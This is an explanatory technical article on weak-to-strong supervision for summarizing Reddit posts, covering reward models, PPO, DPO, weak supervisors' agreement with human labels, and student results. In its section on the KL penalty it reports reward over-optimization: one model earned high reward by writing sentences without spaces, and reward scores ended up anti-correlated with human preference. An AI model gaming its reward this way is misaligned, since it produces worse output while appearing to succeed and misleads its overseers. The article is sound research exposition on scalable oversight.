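# Weak labels and weak reward models for training summarization models

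## Summarizing Reddit posts and supervising a stronger model

Developers train large language models partly on human judgement: people mark which of a model's answers are better, and the developers train the model towards those answers. This works only if people can tell good work from bad. When they cannot reliably check a model's work, their judgements will contain errors, and it is not obvious what a capable model learns from them. Weak-to-strong experiments study this problem by using a small model, the supervisor, in place of the human overseer. A larger model, the student, learns from the supervisor's output. The researchers hold back better labels so they can measure how far the student falls short of what good supervision would have achieved.

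The experiments that introduced this method mostly used questions with one right answer, such as whether a review is positive or negative. In summarization, careful readers of the same post will write different summaries, several of them equally good, so a supervisor can't simply mark a summary as correct. It can rank candidate summaries, which produces preference labels, or write a summary for the student to reproduce. Giving each summary a numerical score is also a form of ranking, because the scores are useful for comparing summaries. Both kinds of supervision lose information, since a preference label marks one candidate as better even when both are poor, and a written example shows only one of many acceptable summaries.

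An invented post will serve as an example throughout. The writer's roommate lost his job in March, owes 340 dollars for electricity and gets upset whenever the subject comes up. The lease runs until August, and the writer asks how to get the money back without losing a friend. Here are two candidate summaries:

> Summary A: Roommate lost his job in March, owes me 340 dollars for electricity and gets upset when I bring it up. Lease runs until August. How do I get the money without losing a friend?

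> Summary B: My roommate has stopped paying the bills and we fight about it all the time. I want to move out before the lease ends. What should I do?

Summary B mentions constant fights and a wish to move out that aren't in the post, and it omits the writer's question. Most readers would choose A. The choice would be harder if B were accurate but left out the lease and the job, because readers would have to weigh brevity against coverage.

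### The TL;DR posts and their human comparisons

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read", which gives researchers many posts summarized by the people who wrote them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started from about 3 million such posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader can follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left 287,790 posts. They then kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, because length affects judgements of quality and very short summaries were usually poor. The final dataset has 123,169 posts, of which they held out about 5% for validation. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, so a model trained on the dataset mostly learns to summarize personal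 stories about relationships.

Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts rather than the CNN and Daily Mail news articles more commonly used at the time, because simple copying works too well on news. Their labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. Simple copying performed badly on Reddit posts.

Reddit users' summaries of their own posts give a model examples to imitate but don't come with quality ratings. To get quality judgments, the team hired labelers through a freelancing platform and two labeling companies and collected 64,832 comparisons between two summaries of the same post. Before reading the post, each labeler wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. The labeler then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The instructions gave most weight to capturing the essence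 of the post, then to clarity and accuracy, and least to conciseness and style, but they set no fixed rule for trading one quality against another. For most comparisons, only one labeler gave a judgment.

The candidate summaries came from the posts' authors and from a changing set of OpenAI models. In the batches that Stiennon and colleagues list, about 44% of the pairs compare the author's summary with a model's, and the rest compare two model summaries. The two largest batches both use one model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One batch has 12,779 pairs that compare the model's summaries with the author's, and the other has 11,346 pairs that compare two of the model's samples. Other candidates came from models that the team had already trained on earlier comparisons. In weak-to-strong work, a student with several billion parameters that trains on these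 pairs therefore learns largely from texts that smaller models wrote, whoever supplies the labels.

The public files differ somewhat from the paper. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole pipeline with open models and counted 116,722 training posts and 92,858 training comparisons. They also found that some candidate summaries in the comparisons exceed the length limit. The typical candidate has about 30 tokens, but the longest has 169, while the longest reference summary has 53, counted the same way.

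People often disagree about which of two summaries is better. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. Agreement fell to about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, and rose to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Some of this disagreement is noise that more labels would remove. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Researchers who had talked a comparison through agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that readers often miss details they would accept as decisive, though discussion also pushes people towards a common answer.

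Other disagreements are about priorities. One post in the dataset describes a bride's anxiety about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covers most of her worries but slightly misstates one, and the other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a similar spread on TL;DR with other judges. People agreed with each other 65% of the time when both summaries came from models that performed well, and 87% of the time when one came from a much worse model. A weak supervisor that matches human labels 65% of the time should therefore be compared with a second person, who would match them about 75% of the time, rather than with perfect agreement. Another person would also dispute roughly a quarter of the "correct"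 labels in a weak-to-strong experiment.

### From comparisons to a trained summarizer

The standard pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers take a language model pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text and continue that training on Reddit posts followed by their reference summaries, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the summary each post's author wrote. The resulting model is the SFT baseline, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes summary $y$ given post $x$. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this training does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice of a synonym. The model also learns to imitate authors who summarized their posts badly.

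Preference labels address both problems. The second stage trains a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT baseline with an added output layer that produces one number, the score $r(x,y)$. People never supply such scores, only choices, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. That rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For summaries A and B of post $x$, it gives the probability that a judge prefers A as

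$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives Summary A a score of 1.2 and Summary B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

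where $y^+$ is the summary with the better label and $y^-$ the other. If the label favours A, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the label favours B, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the reference summaries averaged zero.

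In the third stage the summarizer itself learns, by reinforcement learning. Starting from the SFT baseline, the model writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. This stage needs posts but no reference summaries. The quantity that PPO maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

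$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training. The logarithm, averaged over the summaries that this model writes, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution has moved from the SFT baseline's. The constant $\beta$, which Stiennon and colleagues set to 0.05 for their main models, controls the strength of the penalty. If training has made Summary A about 3,000 times as probable as under the SFT baseline, the logarithm is 8, the penalty is 0.4, and a score of 1.2 becomes a reward of 0.8.

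The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too weak, the model over-optimizes, and its score keeps rising while the real quality of its output falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by training models against one reward model with progressively weaker penalties. According to labelers, light optimization improved the summaries but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Huang and colleagues encountered the problem by accident in two runs of their smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters. It earned a high reward by writing whole sentences without spaces between the words, and a GPT model acting as judge preferred its output to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. A reward model trained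 on a weak supervisor's labels probably has more errors that this kind of training can exploit.

Reinforcement learning is also expensive. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on a known result: for any score $r$, the model that best balances average score against the KL penalty has the form

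$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best model, in other words, takes the baseline's probabilities and tilts them towards high-scoring summaries. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would require a sum over every possible summary. Solving the equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

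The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same post, and there the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the model in training and the SFT baseline, averaged over all labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

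At the start of training, the model and the baseline are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on any pair is 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that after some training the logarithm is +4 for Summary A and −6 for Summary B. The scaled difference is then 1.0, and the loss has fallen to 0.31, as in the reward-model example. The model thus contains its own reward model, whose implicit score for a summary is $\beta$ times the logarithm. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall even while the preferred summary becomes less probable. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit scores of preferred and rejected summaries generally declined together.

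DPO gives a pair more weight the more the student's implicit scores contradict its label, which matters when a weak supervisor provides the labels. If the student favours Summary A by 1.0, the pair gets a weight of 0.27 when the label agrees and 0.73 when the supervisor has wrongly marked B as better. A wrong label on a pair that the student already ranks correctly therefore has almost three times the influence of the right label.

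The evidence on whether DPO or PPO works better is mixed. In the human evaluation by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. But Huang and colleagues found that DPO's implicit scores predicted held-out human choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, at three model sizes and with four random seeds. For a weak supervisor, the more important difference is that DPO can run on a fixed list of pairs that the supervisor labels once. Under PPO, the student keeps writing new summaries, so a reward model must score texts increasingly unlike those it learned from.

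### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The pipeline so far assumes labels from people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), also at OpenAI, replaced these with labels from a model. For their classification tasks, they split a dataset in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on the correct labels of the first half. The supervisor's predictions on the second half became the weak labels, and they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, the performance it could reach under good supervision. In summarization the correct labels are human preferences, so this is the human-label ceiling.

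Training rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor's labels, mistakes included, so it is not obvious that the student should ever do better than the supervisor. However, a large pretrained model may already be able to tell a faithful summary from an unfaithful one. The labels then only have to indicate which task is meant, and a few wrong ones need not prevent the student from learning it. Burns and colleagues found that students regularly outperformed their supervisors. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors.

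Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If a supervisor picks the summary that people preferred in 62% of pairs, and the large model reaches 67% after training on the supervisor's labels and 72% (the ceiling) after training on human labels, the PGR is (67 − 62) / (72 − 62), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it has reached the ceiling. The ratio is unstable when the denominator is small. With a ceiling of 64%, an error of one point in measuring the student's accuracy would move the PGR by 0.5. Summary comparisons are prone to this problem because human disagreement lowers the ceiling.

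Burns and colleagues applied the design to 22 classification datasets, to chess puzzles, and to predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred. On the classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the ChatGPT comparisons, the task closest to ranking summaries, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the text of the replies, without the preference labels, raised that figure by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. This is encouraging for summarization, because students there normally go through supervised fine-tuning before training on any preference labels.

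The study did not test summary writing. Chess was its only generative task, and each puzzle had a single best move. For the ChatGPT comparisons, it measured the accuracy of the reward models but did not run the reinforcement learning that would normally follow. Burns and colleagues left complicated generative tasks for future work, along with the question of whether a reward model trained on weak labels would withstand optimization.

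This design is harder to apply to summaries than to classification, where the supervisor and student answer the same questions and their accuracies can be compared directly. A supervisor that only ranks summaries can be scored on its judgments but not on its writing, so calculating a PGR for writing requires it to write summaries too. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, worked with preference pairs and made a different comparison their main one. Their supervisor learns from the human-labelled part of a dataset and labels the remaining pairs, and the student trains on those pairs with DPO. They then compare this student with the human-label ceiling, a student trained on human labels for the same pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, kept this setup and by default gave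 the supervisor 30% of the human labels.

These studies often report a win rate, the share of posts for which a judge, either a person or a language model such as GPT-4, prefers one model's summary to another's. Some use a gold reward model, a separate reward model not used in training, to score the finished summaries in place of human judges. Afzali and colleagues report gold reward accuracy (GRA), the share of cases in which the gold reward model scores the trained student's output above that of its SFT baseline. If preference training made the student's outputs no better or worse, its GRA would be around 50%.

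## How well weak models judge summaries

Researchers have used three methods to get small models to judge summaries, so that a larger model can learn from the judgements. They prompt a general-purpose language model to compare two summaries, train a small model with DPO and compare its implicit scores, or train a small model to output a score directly. Prompting needs no human preference labels, but both kinds of training need thousands.

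### Getting a label from a small model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompted three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model tuned to follow instructions but not to judge summaries. The prompt contained instructions, the post and two numbered summaries, and ended with text such as "Preferred Response=" for the model to complete with a number. They used only the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token, rescaled to add up to one. These probabilities carry more information than a written answer, which would be the same digit whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

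The order of the summaries can change the answer, so they ran every pair twice and swapped the summaries the second time. Let $p_1(x,A,B)$ be the rescaled probability of "1" when Summary A comes first, and $p_2(x,B,A)$ the rescaled probability of "2" when Summary B comes first. Both are probabilities of choosing A, and the label is their average:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p_1(x,A,B) + p_2(x,B,A)\,\big].$$

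For the two summaries of the roommate post, a model might give A a probability of 0.35 when A comes first and 0.75 when A comes second. It picks the second summary both times, but with a higher probability when that summary is A. The average for A is 0.55, so the label narrowly favours A.

Tao and Li trained their supervisor instead. They started from OPT-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, and split 92,000 TL;DR comparisons in half. Using the human labels of one half, they fine-tuned the model to write the preferred summary of each pair and then trained it with DPO, keeping a frozen copy from before the DPO step. To label the other half, they scored each summary with DPO's implicit reward:

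$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the supervisor after DPO and $\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen copy. The summary with the higher reward gets the better label. If DPO has made Summary A 1.5 times as probable as before and Summary B only 0.9 times as probable, A gets the better label, even if the supervisor is still more likely to write B. Dividing by the frozen copy's probability matters because the raw probability of a text falls with every added word. Summary B is shorter than Summary A, so comparing raw probabilities would tend to favour B.

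Afzali and colleagues took a more direct route. They replaced the layer that produces next-token probabilities with a scoring head, which outputs a single number $s_w(x,y)$, and trained the whole model on human labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. This makes it a reward model in all but name. The summary with the higher score gets the better label:

$$ \hat{y}^{+} = \underset{y \in \{A,B\}}{\arg\max}\; s_w(x,y).$$

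The gap between the two scores also shows how confident the supervisor is, which a label alone does not. The scoring head and the implicit reward each score one summary at a time, so the order of the pair cannot affect the scores.

### Agreement with human labels on TL;DR

Lee and colleagues and Afzali and colleagues both measured how often a model's labels match human labels on TL;DR pairs.

| Model | How it labels | Agreement with human labels |
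|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | Prompting | 62.7% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | Prompting | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 L (large) | Prompting | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Scoring head | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Scoring head | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Scoring head | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Scoring head | 62.9% |

Agreement rises by 15 points from the smallest prompted model to the largest. For the trained models, a fourteenfold increase in parameters adds 2 points.

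Position bias probably explains much of the rise among prompted models. Lee and colleagues showed each model the same pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position, and therefore a different summary, each time. This happened on 18% of pairs for PaLM 2 L, 21% for PaLM 2 S and 56% for PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model. In these cases, PaLM 2 XS picked the second position 99% of the time, while PaLM 2 L picked the first 94% of the time.

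To estimate roughly how much position bias could matter, suppose that a model's averaged label was no better than a coin toss whenever it picked the same position twice. To reach their overall scores, the XS, S and L models would then have had to match people on about 79%, 80% and 84% of the remaining pairs, and the gap between the smallest and largest model would shrink from 15 points to about 5. The assumption is too harsh, since the average keeps some information even in these cases. The pairs that PaLM 2 XS answered consistently were also probably easier than average, which raises its figure. Even so, much of the small model's trouble seems to come from comparing two texts within one prompt, which a scoring head doesn't have to do.

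The wording of the prompt mattered much less. With PaLM 2 L, asking which summary is better gave 76.1% agreement, and detailed instructions like those given to human labelers gave 77.4%. The best result, 78.0%, came from detailed instructions plus a request to explain the choice first. The model wrote its explanation, and Lee and colleagues added it to the prompt before reading the probabilities of "1" and "2". Worked examples lowered agreement, to 69.8% with eight of them. Lee and colleagues also tried ten different single examples with the simple prompt, and none improved on using no example. They chose their prompt by its results with the largest model, so a different one might have suited PaLM 2 XS better.

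The test pairs also stretch the differences between models. Lee and colleagues kept only pairs that labelers had rated 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale, where the labeler was confident that one summary was better. Afzali and colleagues describe only a filter on length. To see why this matters, suppose that a model identifies the truly better summary with probability $q$, that the human label does so with probability $h$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

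$$\text{agreement} = qh + (1-q)(1-h).$$

If the human labels are 95% reliable, as they might be on confident pairs, improving a model from $q = 0.7$ to $q = 0.9$ raises its measured agreement from 68% to 86%. If the human labels are 75% reliable, the same improvement raises it only from 60% to 70%. Some of the difference between the prompted and trained models could therefore come from the pairs rather than the methods.

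The filter also weakens Lee and colleagues' comparison with human judges. They note that 78% is slightly above the 73–77% agreement that OpenAI's researchers found among people. But OpenAI didn't apply this filter, and people would also agree more often if they saw only clear-cut pairs. PaLM 2 L may be about as good as a second person at judging summaries, but this result can't show that it is better.

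Size makes little difference once a model has a trained scoring head, perhaps because human labels teach the small model which features of a summary matter, so it depends less on general ability. Afzali and colleagues suggest instead that choosing the better of two texts is a fairly simple decision. But then even the smallest model should be close to the level of human agreement, and all four are more than ten points below the 75% or so at which a second person would match the labels. Something else may be keeping all four models near 60%, and the amount of labelled data does not seem to be the main limit. When Afzali and colleagues varied the share of human labels used to train OPT-125M on dialogue data, average accuracy rose from 60.4% with a tenth of the labels to 64.8% with three tenths, and then stayed there. They did not repeat this test on summaries.

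The 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS and the 60.7% for the smallest Qwen model don't show that prompting works better for small models. The Qwen model judged harder pairs, but it also had human labels to learn from. When no human labels exist, prompting is the cheaper option. Lee and colleagues estimate that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as paying people.

### Scoring heads compared with DPO labels

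Tao and Li report their labels' accuracy only for dialogue, on an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. The labels from OPT-125M matched the human labels 60.6% of the time.

Afzali and colleagues compared both kinds of trained supervisor, also on Anthropic's dialogue data. They used two small models, OPT-125M and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on the helpful pairs, the harmless pairs and the two combined.

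| Training method | Average agreement with human labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 53.8% | 3,319 seconds |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 54.9% | 4,978 seconds |
| Scoring head | 64.8% | 2,450 seconds |

The scoring head was about 10 points more accurate than Tao and Li's procedure of fine-tuning followed by DPO, and took half as long to train. It should also take less compute to use, because an implicit reward requires running both the trained model and its frozen copy on every text. Afzali and colleagues suggest that the scoring head is more accurate because DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. This penalty helps a model that must keep writing sensible text, but needlessly constrains one that only has to rank.

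The size of the scoring head's advantage is doubtful, however. Afzali and colleagues measured 52.1% for OPT-125M on the combined data with Tao and Li's procedure, barely above chance, whereas Tao and Li had measured 60.6% with the same model on the same dataset. The scoring head's 63.8% is about 12 points above the first figure but only about 3 above the second. The two teams used different training settings and different shares of the human labels. Afzali and colleagues also describe their comparison inconsistently. Their appendix gives the implicit reward, but their main text describes a comparison of raw probabilities, which would favour short replies.

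The evidence for summaries is only indirect. In Huang and colleagues' TL;DR experiments, implicit scores were also less accurate than ordinary reward models, but the models they used were not weak supervisors.

An agreement rate also doesn't show which pairs the supervisor gets wrong. A supervisor that confuses faithful summaries with invented ones does more damage than one that errs only when both summaries are about equally good. Tao and Li used a gold reward model to examine this on the dialogue data. When the supervisor agreed with the human label, the reply it chose scored 2.27 higher than the other on average. When it disagreed, its choice scored 0.36 lower on average, but higher in 44% of these cases.

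An average near zero could also result from large gaps in both directions that cancel out, so a second test is more informative. Tao and Li took 100 pairs of replies on which the supervisor and the human agreed and 100 on which they disagreed. They asked GPT-4 ten times which reply in each pair was better and recorded the share of answers that went to the reply it chose more often. That share averaged 84% when the supervisor and human agreed and 66% when they disagreed. Random answers would give about 62%, so GPT-4 could hardly tell the replies apart on the disputed pairs. This suggests that most of the supervisor's errors were on close calls. If that also holds for summaries, 61% agreement understates how good a supervisor is, because close calls are common among summaries and people disagree on them too.

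### Larger reward models trained on weak labels

In the 2023 ChatGPT experiments of Burns and colleagues, larger reward models trained on weak labels improved little on their supervisors, with a PGR of about 10% that almost never exceeded 20%. Two additions together raised it to roughly 30–40%. The first was the extra round of training on the text of the replies. Burns and colleagues note a possible leak here, because people or stronger models may have written some of those replies. The second was to stop training when the student did best on the true labels, which alone added about 5 percentage points. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating", because an overseer with true labels would not need a weak supervisor. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size made no difference to reward models, although it had helped on chess puzzles.

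The analysis of the students' mistakes is more encouraging. Students did copy some errors. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A student that matches its supervisor on 80% of pairs, when the supervisor is right on only 70%, must share its mistakes on at least 10%. But larger students consistently shared fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to memorize them. This is probably because a small model's errors come from its own limitations, and little in a larger model's pretraining would help it reproduce them.

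Those students were early GPT-4-family models with no training beyond pretraining. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran a similar experiment with newer open models on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, again without summaries. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model on half of the labelled pairs, used it to label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those new labels. With Llama models, the student beat its 1-billion-parameter supervisor on all six datasets, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, and the PGR ranged from 32% to 146%, where a value above 100% means that the student beat the ceiling. With Qwen models, the student beat its supervisor on three datasets and fell behind on the other three, by as much as 3.1 points.

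These PGRs are far above the 10–20% of 2023, but the comparison overstates the improvement. Le and colleagues' supervisors were at most eight times smaller than their students, and the Llama models had learned to follow instructions before the experiment began. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was also sometimes tiny. One Qwen student improved on its supervisor by less than half a point but has a PGR of 173%, because the ceiling was only about a quarter of a point above the supervisor. The student's gain in points is a more reliable measure, and it averaged 1.2 across all twelve cases.

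Le and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether these gains hold when a reward model judges a different kind of data, so they tested each student on the two other datasets in its category. Accuracy fell, and the average distance to the ceiling grew from 1.0 point on familiar data to 6.4 on unfamiliar data. Their breakdown attributes only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels, although the paper's title suggests that weak supervision is to blame. The rest remained when they trained the student on the datasets' original labels. The supervisors also did worse on unfamiliar data, and the students still beat them by an average of 2.4 points across the 24 combinations, twice their lead on familiar data.

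Part of the remaining loss may come from fine-tuning itself. Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites general knowledge from pretraining. They added a penalty on the distance between the student's internal activations and those of a frozen copy, measured on the tokens of each reply. The penalty cut the part of the loss due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 and lengthened training by about 14% in the run they timed.

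In one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained weak supervisors, each with 0.5 billion parameters, on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The supervisors then labelled pairs of conversational replies from the Human-Like DPO dataset, and the researchers used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter student on those labels. The experiment tests whether supervisors trained on comparisons of summaries can give useful labels for conversation.

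They had reason to expect trouble. In an earlier test with distorted images, the student ended up worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. Supervisors that performed about equally well on familiar data also differed much more on unfamiliar data, so it matters which one the student follows. Jeon and colleagues therefore train several supervisors from different random starting points and let the student learn how far to rely on each. In the version for classification, the student's target for an example $x$ is a weighted sum of the supervisors' predictions $f_i(x)$:

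$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i\, f_i(x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i = 1.$$

The weights $\theta_i$ change along with the student during training, so an untrained student could reduce its loss by giving all the weight to whichever supervisor it already resembles. To prevent this, Jeon and colleagues begin with a warm-up that uses equal weights and only examples on which all the supervisors agree. After the warm-up, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it never saw a true label.

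They adapted the method to DPO for the preference experiments and report a 33% improvement over the best alternative. That figure comes from GPT-4o's choices between the students' replies, so it measures how well the student writes rather than how well it judges. It also applies to conversation, not summarization, because the student never trains on summaries.

Lee and colleagues provide the closest evidence on judging summaries. They built reward models from PaLM 2 XS and tested them on a separate set of human TL;DR comparisons. The reward model trained on human labels matched people on 79.3% of pairs, and the one trained on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L matched them on 74.2%. The one trained on labels from PaLM 2 XS itself reached 66.4%, almost 4 points above the 62.7% that PaLM 2 XS had achieved by prompting.

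The supervisor and the reward model are the same size, so this is not a weak-to-strong result, and the two percentages come from different test pairs. A real improvement is still plausible. The labels from PaLM 2 XS contain many errors that depend on the order of the summaries. A reward model sees one summary at a time, so it cannot learn to prefer the second one, and over thousands of pairs these errors should partly cancel out. A larger student would also benefit from this, however well it judges summaries itself.

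More accurate labels did not always produce a more accurate reward model. Labels from the prompt with detailed instructions and an explanation matched people's judgments 78.0% of the time, against 76.1% for the simple prompt. But the reward model trained on the simple prompt's labels reached 77.9% accuracy, almost 4 points higher than the one trained on the more accurate labels. The 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models differ by only 2 points as supervisors on TL;DR, which is therefore too small a gap to predict which would train the better reward model.

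## Training on fixed pairs of summaries labelled by a weak model

The easiest way to use a weak model's judgements is to collect them all before the student starts training. Two studies did this with TL;DR summary pairs and DPO, and their results conflict. Tao and Li found that weak labels produced better students than human labels did at every student size. Afzali and colleagues repeated the method and found that weak labels did worse than human labels with one family of models and about equally well with another.

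### From ranked pairs to a trained student

Tao and Li trained the weak supervisor, OPT-125M, on half of the TL;DR pairs and used it to label the other 46,000. They then trained the student on those 46,000 pairs in two steps. They first fine-tuned it to write the summary the supervisor had chosen in each pair, which gave the SFT baseline, and then ran DPO on the same pairs. To get the human-label ceiling, they ran both steps with human labels instead.

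Each label therefore affects both fine-tuning and DPO. If the supervisor wrongly prefers Summary B of the roommate post, fine-tuning teaches the student to write a summary with invented fights, and DPO teaches it to favour that summary over the accurate one. A wrong label would do little harm at either step if both summaries were good.

The student learns from summaries written by the posts' authors and by OpenAI's models, and the supervisor only ranks them. The model that wrote the two largest batches has ten times as many parameters as OPT-125M, and many of the summaries are probably better than any OPT-125M could write. The student would learn something about summarizing from them even if the supervisor ranked them at random, so it may well write better summaries than its supervisor. Comparing the student with one trained on human labels for the same pairs is therefore more informative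 than comparing it with its supervisor.

Tao and Li's experiment on TL;DR doesn't show that weak labels save human effort. One student is trained directly on 46,000 human labels, and the other is trained on labels from a supervisor that was trained on a different 46,000 human labels. Weak labels save effort only if the supervisor needs fewer human labels than it replaces.

### Higher gold rewards than with human labels

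Tao and Li trained OPT student models of four sizes and scored the models' summaries of held-out posts with a gold reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project.

| Student | Mean gold reward, weak labels | Mean gold reward, human labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 3.29 | 2.71 | +0.58 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 3.76 | 3.45 | +0.31 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 4.03 | 3.83 | +0.20 |
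| OPT, 13 billion | 4.42 | 4.17 | +0.25 |

If these scores behave like Bradley–Terry scores, a lead of 0.20 means the judge would prefer the weakly trained student's summary about 55% of the time, and a lead of 0.58 means about 64%. All four differences are modest and favour the weakly trained student, but they are not independent tests because all four students learned from the same supervisor's labels on the same pairs.

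Tao and Li report one set of TL;DR results and ran their robustness checks on Anthropic's dialogue data. In one check, they divided the data between supervisor and student in five further ways. The 1.3-billion-parameter student then averaged 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels. They give variances of 0.12 and 0.14 and call the result stable. If these figures are variances, the standard error of the difference is about 0.23, which is larger than the difference. If they are standard deviations, the standard error is about 0.08 and the weak labels' lead is more convincing.

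The results also depend on the choice of gold reward model. When Tao and Li scored the dialogue students with the OpenAssistant model, which they also used for TL;DR, the weak labels' lead ranged from −0.01 to +0.07. With another gold reward model, it ranged from about 0.6 to 1.0. The two models score on different scales, but they also disagree about the smallest student, which did slightly worse on weak labels under the OpenAssistant model and had one of the largest leads under the other.

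The choice of $\beta$, which sets the strength of DPO's penalty, may also have favoured the weak labels. On dialogue, students trained on either kind of label did best when $\beta$ was 0.1 or less. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the gold reward by 0.40 with weak labels and by 0.59 with human labels, so the weak labels' lead grew from 0.21 to 0.40. The TL;DR experiment used 0.5, and a smaller value might have narrowed the gap there as well.

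Another dialogue experiment varied the supervisor and kept the 1.3-billion-parameter student. Human labels gave a gold reward of 4.63.

| Supervisor | Student's gold reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 4.55 |
| OPT, 125 million | 4.84 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 4.87 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 4.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, prompted without training | 4.52 |

Tao and Li conclude that the supervisor's size has little effect. The range of results is narrow, but the results for two supervisors with 125 million parameters differ by 0.29, which is more than the difference between OPT-125M and Llama 3. An experiment this noisy could easily miss a moderate effect of size.

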